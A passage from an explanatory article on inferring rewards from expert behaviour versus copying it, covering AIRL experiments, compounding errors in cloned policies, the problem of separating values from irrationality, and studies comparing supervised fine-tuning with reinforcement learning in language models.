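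The source's dynamics enter even when the costs depend only on the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* gives the classical conditions for costs to fit an expert's policy. For every action u,

(P\* − P_u)(I − ρP\*)⁻¹k ≤ 0.

Here k lists the cost of each state, ρ is the discount factor, and P\* and P_u contain the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and under action u. If the expert's policy continues, the expected future cost from each state is (I − ρP\*)⁻¹k. The condition therefore requires that taking action u for one step never leads to a lower future cost than following the expert. Everything except k describes the source, so an analyst who has the wrong dynamics will infer the wrong costs, much as using the model with doubled odds gave 0.18 for the doctor's c instead of 0.1.

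### Mazes and disabled robots

Fu and colleagues tested their remedy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to make its steps harder to distinguish. The classifier uses two functions, g and h, to score a step from state s to state s′ as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function h can account for the shaping, leaving g as an estimate of the reward.

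Their simplest test used environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random dynamics. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and when they changed the dynamics, the best policy for the learned reward performed as well as the best policy for the true reward. A reward that could also depend on the action led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

In a second test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze after a wall had moved. It reached the goal consistently only with AIRL and a state-only reward. With rewards that depended on actions, it headed along the old path, which the wall now blocked.

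The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs with the disabled ant.

| What the ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on a state-only reward from an older method, GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
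| Policy copied from the undamaged ant | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl forwards on its hind legs. The policy copied with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) didn't move the ant forwards at all. GAIL is more elaborate than behaviour cloning, since it lets an agent practise in the source environment until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's.

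The comparison favoured reward learning because each new policy could practise with the disabled ant, while the copied policy got no further training. But practice can't explain the whole difference, because GAN-GCL's policy also practised with the disabled ant and still failed, as did the maze agents whose rewards depended on actions.

When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, scoring 1,238.6 and 1,358.7 respectively on the ordinary ant. Also under unchanged conditions, the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, from 1,839.8 to 891.9, perhaps because the true reward depended partly on the actions. An analyst may therefore have to give up some performance in the source setting to get a reward that transfers.

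The learning program in these tests inferred the reward from expert policies that Fu and colleagues had trained on the true reward. These experts therefore came close to satisfying the assumption that the expert acts optimally. The results show what inference can achieve with such experts, but not how well a reward inferred from people would transfer.

### Mistakes that change the next state

A wrong label at the clinic doesn't affect the next patient, so a clone with a 1% error rate will make about one mistake in every 100 patients.

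A robot's mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where a cloned policy has no examples to follow. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake at 1% of steps while it is on the expert's path, and that every step after its first mistake is also wrong. It will be wrong at about 11 steps on average in a 50-step task, and at about 37 in a 100-step task. This case is pessimistic, because real policies often recover, but it explains why a policy can be highly accurate on an expert's recorded steps and still perform poorly on a long task.

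The clone's mistakes change the mix of cases it faces. Even if the environment and the base rates stay the same, the clone will meet states that were rare or absent in its training data. Screening would have the same problem if the doctor saw the same patients every month, because leaving someone untreated would affect how ill they were at the next visit.

An agent with a good reward and a good model of the dynamics can work out how to get back on course. But the expert's record may contain little information about the reward in states the expert avoided, so the agent may have to extrapolate, as the risk model did for hypothermic patients.

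### Values and irrationality

It is harder to infer what people want when their decisions are systematically flawed, because behaviour depends on both a person's values and how well the person acts on them, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

A second doctor might want to cause errors. She values a false alarm at 0.1 and a miss at 0.9, but always chooses the option she values least. For a patient with a risk of 0.2, she values treating at 0.08 and not treating at 0.18, so she treats. She gives every patient the same label as the first doctor, at the clinic, in the town and anywhere else. A third doctor might have no preferences and apply the same formula out of habit.

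Labels from several hospitals can help distinguish a mistaken base rate from a cost, but they can't distinguish these three doctors, because all three would respond to every change in conditions the same way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to serve the doctors' values, since helping the second doctor would require the opposite of what would help the first.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in general terms in 2018. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, because some badly wrong combinations of values and planning are about as simple as the true one. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values, and can't get those assumptions from behaviour alone.

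One reply is that fairly weak assumptions may be enough. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the expert does as well as possible within some limit. This rules out the doctor who picks the worst option, and is often enough to recover c. They add that decisions made under uncertainty allow more realistic kinds of error. A doctor who knew for certain who was having a heart attack could go wrong only by making random slips or by always failing to treat. When she is uncertain, she can also give some evidence too much or too little weight. This reply is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that some assumption about the expert is needed, because it supplies one.

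An analyst can also ask the doctor what she wants, or watch how she reacts when she learns that she missed a case. Her answers and reactions are also behaviour, so they could be reinterpreted to fit the second doctor's perverse values, but few people would take that explanation seriously. It is harder to choose when both explanations are believable. The radiologists, for example, seemed to mind missed cancers less in the laboratory than in the clinic, and deciding whether their values or their beliefs had changed requires an assumption or further evidence.

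### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often act before they know what they like. A viewer may try several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, and an observer who treats each early choice as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The learner sees the reward of each action it takes, while the observer sees only the actions. The paper's mathematical guarantees about what the observer can infer depend on how the learner learns.

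Suppose first that the learner has "no regret", meaning its average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last action is the best one. If the learner's total shortfall is at most f(T) after T steps, the observer's is at most 1 + f(T), where the extra 1 covers the first step. But no method can guarantee that the observer will recover the reward itself, because a viewer who settles on thrillers, for example, need not reveal whether they prefer comedies or westerns.

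The successful strategy here is a form of copying. It works while the same options remain available but gives no guidance if the thrillers disappear from the catalogue.

The observer can learn more from a "Boltzmann-rational" learner, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βR). Here R is the learner's current estimate of the action's reward, and β measures how consistently it picks the option it rates higher. As the learner's estimates approach the truth, the observer can infer from how often it chooses each option how much better one is than another. If β is 1 and the viewer chooses thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, the reward for thrillers is about 1 higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method of estimating rewards from average frequencies works both for a single repeated choice and for tasks with several states.

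The observer still has to know β. If β were 2, the same frequencies would imply a difference of only 0.5, so a consistent viewer with a mild preference looks the same as an erratic viewer with a strong one. The observer can separate values from irrationality using these frequencies only by assuming the form and amount of irrationality in advance.

The doctor's task is easier in one respect than in the impossibility result for no-regret learners, which allows the reward of each action to vary freely. If all patients share one c, knowing the best action at every risk also reveals the risk at which the best action changes, which is c. A doctor who was still learning could therefore reveal her costs once her cutoff had settled, even if she made no informative mistakes. The analyst would need to leave out her early labels or give them less weight.

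### Fine-tuning and reward training in language models

Developers adapt language models in two ways that resemble copying and reward learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, so it is a form of behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own responses and makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a change of rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used directions such as "left" and "slightly right". In both tasks, the prompt stated the new rule. The table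 gives percentages under the new rules, for whole games in the card task and for single steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

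Reinforcement learning improved every result, while fine-tuning made every result worse. But the gains in the card game were small, and Chu and colleagues found that the model first needed some fine-tuning to stabilize its output format.

In Chu and colleagues' test, a program that checked the answers supplied the reward, so nobody inferred it from people. The test also differs from the screening comparison because neither language model got any further training under the new rules, whereas the inferred-cost method recalculates the doctor's decisions using the town's risks. Chu and colleagues were comparing two policies with different training histories, rather than a policy with a reward.

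Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of fine-tuning and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" then had to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. Lin and colleagues also built "fake" versions, in which the prompt asked for the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. In Sokoban, the models did about as well in the fake version as in ordinary play. They could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old commands, much as the clone keeps its cutoff of 0.59.

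The instructions had been the same in every training example, so nothing in training required the models to use them. When Lin and colleagues gave each Sokoban example a random set of command words and explained them in the prompt, performance with unfamiliar commands rose sharply, while success in the fake version collapsed. Models trained only on answers still did poorly on harder puzzles, but adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples helped. Fine-tuning with both varied prompts and reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

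A clone of the doctor could improve in the same way. Suppose it trains on labels from the three hospitals where 2%, 20% and 50% of patients have the disease, with the base rate as an input. If the doctors all have c = 0.1, their cutoffs are 1.85, 0.59 and −0.10, which lie on a straight line when plotted against the log odds of disease. A clone that fits this line would choose the correct cutoff of 1.00 at a hospital with a base rate of 10%, without anyone inferring c. With labels from only one hospital, the base rate would be constant, and so as uninformative as Lin and colleagues' fixed instructions.

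The amount of data matters as well. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning often uses a single correct answer. They trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised the model's average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse. Fine-tuning came close when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had, about 39,000. It caught up when they added some 98,000 incorrect attempts, which may still have contained useful steps.

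The best fine-tuned version did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its examples came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained, so most of the behaviour it copied had been learned from a reward. Hou and colleagues show that a copy can generalise well if it has enough good examples, but not that a developer could do without a reward. The reward again came from an automatic check of the answers.

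Other work also suggests that the original contrast is less general. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long step-by-step reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities more than whether it gains new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning often has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but says relatively small models can sometimes reason better after copying a stronger model.

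The demonstrations in these critiques came mostly from search programs and other models. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, for example, a search program solved the Sokoban puzzles and a model wrote the reasoning. The studies provide good evidence that varied examples help a copied policy cope with change, but little evidence about rewards inferred from people.

To test the parallel with the doctor, researchers would need to collect demonstrations from people and infer a reward from them. They would then change the conditions, retrain one model on the inferred reward under the new conditions, and compare it with a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The demonstrators would have to judge the results, since a model could match their old behaviour without doing what they now wanted. Researchers would also need to consider which features of a response the reward can depend on. If it can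 depend on any feature, it may favour whatever the demonstrators happened to write, and training on it would then add little to copying them.
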